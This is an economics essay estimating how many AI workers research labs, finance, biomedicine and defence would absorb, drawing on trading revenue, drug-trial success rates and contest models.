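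Delays in releasing models can either weaken or strengthen a developer's reasons to keep AI workers for research. A delay postpones the revenue from research and gives rivals time to catch up, which makes research less valuable. But if the delay applies only to customers, the developer can use its best AI workers only on its own projects. In August, Dylan Patel complained that OpenAI was holding back Astra and had stopped training for two weeks, and that Anthropic had not released the model widely thought to be the successor to Mythos. He said that even OpenAI's own staff did not have wide access to Astra, so that delay limited internal use as well as customer use. OpenAI released Astra later in the year.

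### Are developers moving compute into research?

Dylan Patel expects developers to use a shrinking share of their compute for customers even as revenue per megawatt rises, though he acknowledges that most people expect the opposite. He thinks the executives and boards of OpenAI and Anthropic would rather build AGI, which they expect to be far more profitable, than pay dividends. He says they serve customers mainly to pay for more training compute, and don't calculate the discounted returns.

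He also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the shift had been going on for about three months. Anthropic was adding more compute each month, but its annualised revenue was growing more slowly than its peak rate of $25 billion a month. He concluded that a larger share of the new compute must be going to R&D. But revenue growth could also have slowed because customers moved to cheaper models, because the best models were not for sale, or because some of the new chips were not yet in full use.

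Anthropic's accounts give his conclusion some support, since the share of its compute spending that went to serving customers seems to have fallen in 2026. But the share OpenAI spent on research fell in 2025, so the two companies have not followed a common trend.

The decision matters more as these two companies grow. Dylan Patel expects them to take up to half of the world's new AI compute by the end of 2027. If they had half of all compute and used 60% of it for research, their research would use 30% of the world's total. He thinks they could reach 70% to 80% of new compute in 2028, but only by paying $25 to $50 million per megawatt. As the table shows, these prices would leave much less money for research unless revenue per megawatt also rose.

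Some smaller developers have more compute than they can use. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited AI chip brokers who had noticed AI startups quietly looking for ways out of their commitments. These startups may have ordered too many servers, but they evidently valued the rental income more than further research.

This is evidence against the idea that every developer can always make good use of more research compute. But it fits Dylan Patel's account of the leading developers quite well, because he expects companies that earn less from their chips to rent them to companies that earn more. SpaceX and Meta face the same decision on a much larger scale. Both are building capacity before they have customers for it, and can use it themselves or rent it to OpenAI or Anthropic.

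The brokers' reports don't show how many servers are involved, so they can't establish whether demand for compute is weakening in general. The price of renting chips would be better evidence, because it should stay high if the leading developers want the surplus and fall if nobody does. The rise in rents earlier in 2026 and Anthropic's expensive short-term deals suggest strong demand, but both predate the brokers' reports.

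### Would AI research outbid other uses?

The incentive to do research could become much stronger as AI approached human level. In the 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman what would happen once AI at least matched the best human researchers at everything that matters for AI progress. Shulman answered that "AIs wind up being applied where the returns are highest", and that improving AI software would have especially high returns at first. Better software can make all existing chips more productive almost immediately, whereas a new chip design takes months to produce its first chips and doesn't improve those already in data centres.

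Dylan Patel's figures suggest how much a research discovery could be worth to an AI developer. If a developer with 5,000 megawatts found a way to get 1% more work out of its chips, it would gain the equivalent of 50 megawatts of compute, which would cost $500 to $750 million a year to rent. A developer with 200 megawatts would gain only $20 to $30 million a year from the same discovery. The largest developers should therefore be willing to pay the most for AI researchers, unless smaller ones can sell their discoveries.

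Shulman also expects large advantages from doing the research in one place. With twice as much compute, a single community of AI researchers could work twice as fast, which he considers much more valuable than having two separate communities. He imagines a very large company or group of companies, probably under government supervision, using a large fraction of the world's compute. But its AIs would also do ordinary jobs for customers. He claims that AI software would offer the highest returns at first, which leaves room for other uses once the best research projects have enough workers.

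In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour and that some people, including new researchers at OpenAI, earn more than $1,000. He estimates that an H100 chip, which costs about $30,000, has roughly the processing power of a human brain, though less memory. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, a chip that did $100-an-hour work would earn back its price in 300 hours, and one that did the work of an OpenAI researcher would do so in 30. According to the episode's introduction, the number of outstanding AI researchers would quickly grow from 10,000 to 10 million or more.

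Wages are weaker evidence that developers would keep AI workers for research than the effect of software on existing chips is. Researchers are expensive partly because they are scarce, and the ten-millionth AI researcher might be worth far less than $1,000 an hour. Shulman's list of people who earn that much also includes financiers and senior executives, so allocating AI workers by wages alone would also put them in finance and management.

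The software argument depends on how quickly good research projects run out. Shulman guesses that each doubling of software efficiency takes about 25% to 35% more effort than the last, which would leave plenty of worthwhile research for a workforce that doubles each time. If the effort rose much faster, or if experiments needed more compute than developers had, an additional AI worker would soon be worth more to a customer than to the developer's own research. Even on Shulman's assumptions, software eventually approaches the limits of the hardware. AI workers would then move to other projects, such as designing chips and running robots.

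Customers can also compete with research for the best AI labour today. Dylan Patel says that OpenAI uses the fastest version of GPT-5.6 for its own work, where he thinks it is worth far more than to outsiders. But OpenAI also sells that version to Jane Street, a trading firm, under an exclusive contract. If every hour of its use were worth more to OpenAI than to outsiders, OpenAI would do better to keep all of it.

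## How many AI workers would finance absorb?

Jane Street can afford OpenAI's fastest model because a small advantage in trading can earn a lot of money. But most people in finance do other work, such as processing insurance claims, assessing loan applications, answering customers and looking for fraud. An extra AI trader mostly earns money that another trader would have made, while an extra AI worker processing claims saves the insurer money whatever other insurers do.

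### Office work in banks and insurers

About 6.7 million Americans work in finance and insurance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Matching all their hours would take less than 5% of the 140 million AI workers at the low end of Epoch AI's supply estimate. Because the number of claims and loan applications grows slowly, much of the demand for additional AI workers would end once AI had taken over the existing work. But some tasks could expand a great deal. A bank could investigate every unusual transaction instead of a sample, or give a customer with $5,000 in savings the kind of advice that only rich customers get now.

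Banks spend little on AI compared with what they pay their staff. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI and saved about as much. JPMorgan has more than 300,000 employees, so it spent roughly $6,000 a year on AI per employee.

### Why a trader's gain can exceed the benefit to others

Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) explains how information can make one person rich without making society richer. Suppose a trader learns on Monday that the wheat harvest has failed, a day before the official report. The trader buys wheat, the price rises on Tuesday, and the trader makes $1 million. The seller misses out on the same $1 million, and there is no more wheat than before. The trader would have paid up to $1 million for the early news, although it was worth nothing to the trader and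 the seller combined.

The news would have been useful to society if it had come in time for farmers elsewhere to plant more. Hirshleifer's argument is therefore strongest for facts that everyone will soon learn anyway, and weaker for information that changes what people produce.

Trading on information also makes prices more accurate, and other people can use those prices for free. But Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can't reveal everything traders know. If they did, no one could earn back the cost of collecting information, so everyone would stop collecting it. Prices would then reveal nothing, and collecting information would become profitable again. In their model, the market settles in between. Prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, because prices also move for unrelated reasons, such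 as a pension fund selling shares to pay pensions.

The model gives a formula for how much prices leave out. Let *c* be the cost of the information, and *a* a measure of how much traders dislike risk. Then

uncertainty of someone who sees only the price / uncertainty of someone who bought the information = *e*^(2*ac*)

where uncertainty is the variance of what the asset will pay. If *ac* is 0.1, people who see only the price face 22% more uncertainty than informed traders. If AI made the information ten times cheaper, they would face only 2% more.

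Cheaper information attracts more buyers in this model, but each of them gains less from it. Once the cost *c* is low, the number of informed traders grows roughly in proportion to 1/√*c*. A tenfold fall in cost then roughly triples the number of informed traders and cuts total spending on the information by about two thirds. The price elasticity of demand is therefore 0.5, half the value invented for finance in the five-field example. However, this result covers only one piece of information, and cheap AI workers would also collect facts that no one bothers to collect now.

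### The race for speed

Traders also compete to act first on information that is already public. When the price of a futures contract on American shares changes in Chicago, the price of a fund that holds the same shares takes a moment to catch up in New York. The first trader to act gets the difference. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Years of investment in faster connections had raised the speed a trader needed to compete, but the profit on each opportunity had barely changed.

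In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) estimated how much money is at stake in races between high-frequency traders. They used the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange, including orders that arrived too late, because ordinary trading records leave out the traders who lose. Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute, and races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest possible price change. Across the world's stock markets, the races were worth around $5 billion a year.

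A language model takes far longer than that to produce a word, so AI workers could not take part in these races, but they could write faster trading software or design faster chips. If firms spent the whole $5 billion on AI workers at $50,000 a year each, they could hire 100,000. Other markets, such as currencies and bonds, would add to this number.

### Why one firm's return is a poor guide

Suppose ten equal firms share $10 billion a year in trading revenue. One of them spends $200 million a year on AI traders, and its share rises from 10% to 15%, which brings in another $500 million. When the other nine do the same, each firm's share returns to 10%, but each now pays $200 million a year for AI traders. Any firm that stopped would lose business to the others.

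AI traders may somewhat increase the total amount that firms earn from trading, for example by making it profitable to trade assets that few people trade today. But firms can't keep spending more on AI traders than trading brings in.

A single firm's revenue per employee can be a misleading guide to how many AI workers finance would absorb. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that Jane Street had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 with 3,500 employees, or about $11 million each. If a million AI traders each brought in as much, they would earn $11 trillion a year, about 30 times what all the world's banks and trading firms made from trading in 2025.

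### What trading firms buy

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh's August interview about AI developers' finances, Dylan Patel called Jane Street one of Anthropic's biggest customers. He said the firm gains far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns by selling them, but he gave no figures. Jane Street sponsors the podcast.

Jane Street's computing contracts are better evidence that it values AI highly. CoreWeave (2026), which rents out AI chips, announced in April that Jane Street would spend about $6 billion on its services. Jane Street has also agreed to pay another provider, Crusoe, roughly $13 billion over five years, according to The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe*, though neither company has confirmed this. If the CoreWeave contract also runs for five years, the two cost $3.8 billion a year.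 That is about a tenth of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue, and also about a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, estimated at close to $40 billion a year (You).

Jane Street also wants its own data centres. In *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, 杨 cites a Bloomberg report that the firm is looking for another 100 to 200 megawatts. Dylan Patel thinks a leading Chinese developer has about that much in total. Ron Minsky, who helps run Jane Street's technology, said the firm had tens of thousands of AI chips and expected to have hundreds of thousands soon.

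Many of these chips will not run AI workers. Jane Street plans to use the new capacity to train models that predict prices, which people would not otherwise do by hand. McMurray writes in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that trading firms also use language models to look for useful signals in messy material such as satellite images, which is closer to AI labour.

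High revenue is also weak evidence that AI makes trading more profitable. Jane Street's 2025 revenue includes gains on long-term investments, and the firm invested early in Anthropic and CoreWeave, so it has made money from owning AI companies as well as from using AI. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, report that the July loss came partly from the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI. Even so, Jane Street's 2026 revenue had passed $40 billion by mid-August.

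Its rival Citadel Securities had a record $7.3 billion of trading revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. This fell to $3.4 billion in the third quarter, according to a Chinese-language newspaper report, 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). Trading firms earn more when markets are volatile, which probably explains most of the change, since the firm's ability to use AI is very unlikely to have halved in three months.

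### An upper bound for AI traders

The total revenue from trading gives a rough limit on how many AI traders firms could pay for:

number of AI traders = trading revenue × share spent on AI labour / price of an AI worker-year

In 2025, trading firms such as Jane Street made $114 billion and banks made $261 billion, a total of about $375 billion, according to the research firm Coalition Greenwich (Hedgeweek, *Non-bank trading firms surge*, 2026).

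The price of an AI worker is much less certain. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a gigawatt of compute might support about a million AI office workers, or one kilowatt each. At the usual $10 to $15 million per megawatt per year, the compute for one worker would cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. If the developer earned $50 million per megawatt per year, as Anthropic has at its best, the customer would pay $50,000 a year. The table uses both prices and the $5,000 from the five-field example. The shares are assumptions.

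| Share of trading revenue spent on AI labour | AI traders at $50,000 | AI traders at $12,500 | AI traders at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 million | 3 million | 7.5 million |
| 30% | 2.25 million | 9 million | 22.5 million |
| 100% | 7.5 million | 30 million | 75 million |

Jane Street's two contracts come to about 10% of its revenue, although much of that money will pay for prediction models. A share of 30% would be very high for the whole industry, because revenue also has to cover salaries, exchange fees, interest and the owners' profits. At 100%, nothing would be left for these, so the bottom row is an upper limit that firms could not sustain.

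The revenue figure includes money that AI traders could not earn. Of the trading firms' $114 billion, $84 billion came from trading and investing their own capital, including gains on stakes in private companies. Banks also earn part of their revenue from long client relationships and from designing products for clients. If the bank figure covers only the 12 largest investment banks, which had revenue of $174.7 billion according to Coalition Greenwich (2026), the total falls by almost a quarter.

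On the other hand, the figure leaves out hedge funds and other investment managers, which also pay for better information. If including them doubled the total, every number in the table would double. Trading revenue may also keep growing. Trading firms' revenue rose by 45% in 2025, but Coalition Greenwich said it was unclear whether returns this high would last. Over a longer period, trading revenue would probably grow with the economy, which would raise the limit.

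These corrections don't change the conclusion much. At $12,500 each, 30% of trading revenue would pay for 9 million AI traders, or 18 million if hedge funds doubled the total. A price this low fits Epoch AI's high estimate of the supply, 700 million, and 18 million is less than 3% of that. At $50,000 each, trading firms and banks around the world could pay for only 2.25 million, a third of the number of people already working in American finance and insurance. Finance would therefore probably use most of its AI workers on office work rather than trading, even if trading firms paid the highest prices for the best models.

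### What finance does to growth

Finance helps the economy grow when it moves money from worse projects to better ones, and even a small improvement could be worth a lot. Suppose the world invests $30 trillion a year, and AI raises the annual return on new investment from 10% to 10.1%. Each year's investment would then produce an extra $30 billion a year, and after ten years the gain would reach about $300 billion a year, ignoring wear and tear. Spending 30% of trading revenue on AI traders would cost about $112 billion a year, which the gain would exceed from the fourth year. If the return rose only to 10.01%, the gain would still be far below the cost after ten years.

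The gain depends on whether AI traders change what companies build. Making a share price accurate ten millionths of a second earlier doesn't affect whether a company builds a factory, so the speed race contributes almost nothing. Jane Street holds some of its positions for hours or weeks, but that is still short compared with the time it takes to plan a factory. Research into which companies will do well over several years is more likely to help. Lending is also more likely to help, because an AI worker could study a small company's accounts more carefully than a bank can afford to today. Lending decisions are part of the office work, so AI office workers in finance may do more for growth than AI traders.

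Trading also takes people and chips away from other work. Jane Street's machine learning interns often adapt recent papers on language models to financial markets, and people who can do that could also work for an AI developer. The chips matter less for now. Jane Street wants 100 to 200 megawatts, which is 1% to 2% of the more than 10 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have between them by the end of 2026.

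At one kilowatt each, 9 million AI traders would need 9 gigawatts, almost a third of the 30 gigawatts that he expects the world to add in 2026. If trading firms bought that much capacity while chips were still scarce, they could noticeably slow growth. He expects the world to add another 50 gigawatts in 2027 and 70 in 2028, so within a few years the 9 million traders would take up a much smaller share of the total.

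## What limits the use of AI workers in biomedicine?

People would give up a great deal to live longer and healthier lives, so finding cures is extremely valuable. But an extra AI researcher may add little if research can go only as fast as laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which test drugs on people.

### How much are longer lives worth?

Economists can work out the value of a longer life from what people give up to avoid a small risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $700 a year less for a safer job, and one fewer of them dies each year as a result. Together they give up $7 million for each life saved. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2005) estimates that the rise in American life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 was worth about $3.2 trillion a year, or half of average annual GDP over the period. It puts the value of a further 1% fall in cancer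 deaths at nearly $500 billion.

A 10% fall in deaths from all causes would be worth almost $20 trillion to current and future Americans, according to Murphy and Topel. Progress against one disease also makes progress against others more valuable, since a person who survives a heart attack may live long enough to need a cancer drug. The fall in mortality since 1970 raised the value of later advances by almost 20%.

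Demand for health may also grow faster than the economy. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), try to explain why health's share of American spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. A third car adds much less to a person's life than the first did, whereas an extra year of life does not lose its value in this way. In a simple version of their model, the best division of spending is

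health spending / other spending = *η*ₕ / *η*꜀

where *η*ₕ is the percentage by which life expectancy rises with 1% more health spending, and *η*꜀ is the percentage by which a year of life becomes more enjoyable with 1% more of everything else. As people get richer, *η*꜀ falls, so health should get a larger share.

In a hypothetical example, a year of life is worth four times what a person spends in a year on everything except health, and health gets 15% of all spending. If non-health spending doubles, a year of life becomes worth nine times the new amount, under one of the standard assumptions in Hall and Jones's model about how quickly extra consumption loses value. The best share for health then rises to 28%. Hall and Jones's projections of this share typically pass 30% by the middle of this century.

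They calculate how much a country should spend on health, which may differ from what it does spend. The result also depends on *η*ₕ, because spending more makes no sense if the money no longer extends life. Most health spending pays for care rather than research, so a richer country might employ many AI workers to handle hospital paperwork or read scans, even if its laboratories had no use for more AI researchers.

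### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter, or having more smart workers, helps with a task. It gives the example of an air force with too few planes, which gains nothing from more pilots. The essay lists things that can limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. Most of these limits apply to biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years.

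If a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a year and 20 AI workers can plan and analyse all of them, a 21st worker can help only by improving the choice of experiments. Raising the share that produce something useful from 10% to 11% would give the laboratory ten more useful experiments a year. After a few more workers, the gain from each additional one would probably shrink.

Amodei nevertheless expects the returns to be high, because a few discoveries have driven much of the progress in biology. Most of these are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes in general. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at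 least ten times as fast, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

The forecast depends on doing many projects at once. If a discovery needs five year-long experiments in sequence, it will take at least five years however many AI workers are assigned to it, but they could work on a hundred such discoveries in the same period. This is why Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year.

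The evidence for high returns is suggestive at best. Scientists who make several major discoveries may owe some of them to better funding and equipment, which AI workers would also need. In hindsight, someone could have discovered CRISPR's use earlier, but it is hard to know how many equally promising ideas would have failed.

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast begin only when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks, which he wrote might happen as early as 2026. AI in late 2026 still needed too much help with experiments to fit this description, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

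### How much time can faster discovery save?

A simple invented example shows how trials limit the effect of AI on a single drug. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: three for discovery, six for trials and one for the regulator's review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the drug takes 0.3 + 6 + 1 = 7.3 years, so development is only 1.37 times as fast. In general, if discovery becomes *k* times faster,

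speed-up = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/*k*)

Even if discovery were instant, the overall process would be only 1.43 times as fast. Halving the length of the trials would give the same speed-up without any change in discovery.

A real drug, rentosertib, has followed a similar course. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills people within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that discovery took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. After discovery, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

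Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. With ordinary discovery times, approval would come in 2033 or 2034. If the rest goes to plan, AI will have made the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

Automated laboratories face the same limit, because they mainly speed up discovery. Insilico has robotic laboratories too, yet Proffitt calls its large final trial "surprisingly traditional". The trial will give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for a year. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and Insilico expects to enrol the last in November 2028. Enrolment would therefore take 26 of the 48 months between the first patient and the hoped-for approval. The last patient's treatment would take another 12, and analysis, paperwork and review the remaining 10.

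AI workers could help with some of this by finding suitable patients and preparing documents, but they can't shorten the year of treatment as long as the trial measures how much lung capacity patients lose in a year. A better drug would save more time. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that worked three times as well could be tested in about 36 patients instead of 320. Insilico could enrol that many in about three months at the same rate. Regulators might still insist on more patients to check for rare side effects.

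Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. If AI found drugs with very large effects, trials would therefore hold back progress much less than the ten-year example suggests.

### What if more drugs succeed?

Most drugs that enter trials fail. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures showing that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3. The first row of the table uses these figures, with 27.5% for phase 3, and the other rows show hypothetical improvements.

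| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Pass all three | Drugs tested per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA figures | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 6% | 16 |
| Better phase 1 | 87.5% | 33% | 27.5% | 8% | 13 |
| Phase 2 rate doubles | 70% | 66% | 27.5% | 13% | 8 |
| All three improve | 87.5% | 66% | 55% | 32% | 3 |

A company that starts trials of 16 drugs a year would get about one success a year at the FDA's success rates and about five at those in the last row. Faster discovery alone would still bring about one success a year, but 2.7 years sooner. The success rate therefore matters far more than the speed of discovery for a company that can afford a fixed number of trials.

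Raising the phase 3 success rate is especially valuable because these trials are the largest. Doubling the phase 2 success rate halves the number of drugs a company must start with, but the company still needs about 3.6 phase 3 trials for each success unless the phase 3 rate also rises.

### How have AI-designed drugs done in trials?

So far, AI seems to have improved drugs' success rates more in phase 1 trials than in phase 2. Jayatunga and colleagues looked at drugs from more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports their counts as 21 successes out of 24 drugs in phase 1 and 4 out of 10 in phase 2.

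There are so few drugs in the sample that the true phase 1 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, and the phase 2 rate from 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also notes that much of the data came from the companies themselves, and that some companies called a drug "AI-discovered" when AI had done only one step.

If the difference between the phases is real, it may be because phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, which AI can learn to design well, whereas phase 2 tests whether blocking a particular protein helps patients at all (*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*). Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, attribute the phase 1 results to the fact that most AI projects involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely to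 begin with.

Several drugs developed with AI have failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics's drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion's REC-994 had limited benefits, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. These failures don't show that drugs developed with AI do worse than others, since most drugs fail.

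Rentosertib's early results were promising. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. But AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports overlapping uncertainty ranges, from 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Generate Biomedicines' asthma treatment, GB-0895, is in two phase 3 trials, each planned to enrol 786 patients. The company expects to finish enrolment in the first half of 2028.

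No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by November 2026. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion upfront. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA agreed in September to a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Priority review saves only months. In the ten-year example, even abolishing the one-year review would save less time than halving the length of the trials.

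Approval of the Nimbus drug would be only weak evidence for AI in drug discovery, because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds and targeted a protein that researchers already knew about. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

These drugs also come from AI systems that are several years old. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico designed rentosertib with specialised programs rather than agents that could run a research project. An AI worker that could plan experiments, notice errors and revise its hypotheses about the biology might do better in phase 2. Trials of drugs from such workers have barely begun, and most will not have final results before the 2030s.

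### How many AI workers would drug companies pay for?

Drug development can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. As a rough illustration, if companies spent 30% of that $2.6 billion on AI workers for each of 50 drugs a year, they could pay for about 3 million workers at $12,500 each, one of the prices in the finance example. That is less than 1% of the 700 million AI workers in Epoch AI's high estimate of supply. If AI made drugs cheaper to develop or more likely to succeed, companies would develop more of them, but ten times as many trials would need about ten times as many patients.

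Investors are already paying for AI drug research, but the sums are small compared with those in finance. Wu (2026), in *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*, reports on a company that uses AI to search plants and microbes for possible drugs and has three drugs in human testing. The $311 million it raised must cover more than AI, and is still less than a tenth of what Jane Street's two computing contracts may cost in a single year.

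A company usually earns much less from a drug than the drug is worth to patients. Suppose a new drug provides $10 billion worth of better health and costs $2.6 billion to develop. While the patent lasts, the company earns $2 billion after production costs. Then other companies sell copies for little more than they cost to make. The drug is worth $7.4 billion more than it costs to develop, but the company would lose $600 million, so it would not start the project. Drugs for diseases that mostly affect poor people earn even less compared with the good they do.

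Patents also reward faster discovery less than faster trials. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application. In the ten-year example, a company that applies at the end of discovery still faces seven years of trials and review, which leaves 13 years of protected sales. Faster discovery brings those sales forward by 2.7 years, which makes them worth about 29% more today at a 10% interest rate, but it doesn't add any protected years. Halving the trials would bring the sales forward by three years and add three years of protection, although many countries already extend patents to make up for some of the time lost in trials.

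Companies also learn from each other's drugs. Zasocitinib blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, a psoriasis drug that Bristol Myers Squibb already sold. Once Sotyktu had shown that blocking this protein helps patients, other companies could design new molecules with much less risk of failure. *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* (Taylor, 2026) reports that zasocitinib beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison. Bristol Myers Squibb therefore paid for some of the knowledge that may now help a competitor take its customers, and spillovers like this weaken the incentive to do research.

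The incentive can also be too strong. Some of Takeda's sales will come from patients who would otherwise have taken Sotyktu, and those patients gain only the difference in benefit between the two drugs. If ten companies each used thousands of AI workers to make slightly different versions of one profitable drug, much of that work would only move customers between companies, just as much trading only moves money between traders. Too many AI workers may therefore go to research on proven, profitable drugs, and too few to basic biology, where a discovery may help everyone but earn its owner almost nothing.

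### Why health gains barely show in GDP

GDP counts a life-extending pill at its price, which can be far less than the value of the extra life it provides. Suppose a million retired Americans each buy a $1,000 pill that gives them another healthy year. If a healthy year is worth $150,000, they gain $150 billion, but the pills add at most $1 billion to GDP. GDP per person could fall, because there would be more retired people but the same number of workers. NBER's *The Value of Health and Longevity*, a summary of Murphy and Topel's work, reports that counting longer lives as output would raise estimates of American output per person by 10% to 50%, depending on the period.

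Better health raises GDP when it lets people work more or for longer. This effect would shrink as AI took over more work, since an extra hour of human labour would add a smaller share to total output. If a country moved a tenth of its AI workers from factories and offices to medical research, its GDP might therefore take longer to double, even if its people lived much longer.

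## How much AI labour would defence and cybersecurity claim?

The number of AI workers a country wants for defence depends on what its rivals have. An AI worker that plans air defences, for example, is useful mainly because another country has missiles, while a cure helps patients whatever other researchers are doing. Companies that protect computer networks similarly need enough protection to stop whoever attacks them. Trading firms also compete this way, but they can't keep spending more than trading earns, whereas a government can raise taxes or borrow to pay for its defence.

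### A contest between two equal sides

The economist Gordon Tullock published the simplest model of such a contest in 1980. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V* to each of them. If one side spends *x* and the other *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). After subtracting its own spending, it can expect to gain

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

A side spending *x* against a rival's *y* for a prize worth *V* benefits from spending more until the last dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. If the sides are equal, *x* = *y* and each spends *V*/4. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had spent a single dollar, but together they have spent half the prize's value.

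In the table, the prize is worth an invented $400 billion, and both sides spend money only on AI workers.

| Price of an AI worker per year | Spending by each side | Side A's AI workers | Side B's AI workers | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 for both | $100 billion | 2 million | 2 million | 50% |
| $5,000 for both | $100 billion | 20 million | 20 million | 50% |
| $5,000 for A, $50,000 for B | $33 billion | 6.6 million | 0.66 million | 91% |

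When AI labour becomes ten times cheaper for both sides of a contest, each side employs ten times as many AI workers but is no more likely to win. Total spending on AI labour doesn't change, so the price elasticity of demand is exactly one, which is the value assumed for defence and cybersecurity in the five-field example.

If only one of two rivals gets cheaper labour, both spend less. The other rival greatly reduces its effort because it would probably lose, and the one with cheaper labour can then win with fewer workers. An arms race would therefore employ the most AI workers when the rivals have equally good and equally cheap AI.

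These results assume that doubling a side's spending doubles its odds of winning. The effect could be smaller in a real war, where extra AI analysts can't make up for missing ammunition. If doubling spending raised the odds by only about 40%, each side would spend $50 billion instead of $100 billion. The value of the prize is even harder to estimate. A country that feared conquest might be willing to spend nearly everything it had, and its budget rather than the *V*/4 rule would then limit the number of AI workers.

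### What cheaper attacks do to defenders

Most criminals who attack computer networks do it for money, so a company can deter them by making attacks unprofitable. For example, a gang that pays skilled hackers $20,000 for each attempt and earns $100,000 from each success would attack any company where its chance of success is above 20%. If AI cut the cost of an attempt to $200, attacks would be profitable wherever the chance is above 0.2%. A company that was just secure enough to deter the gang before would have to become a hundred times harder to break into.

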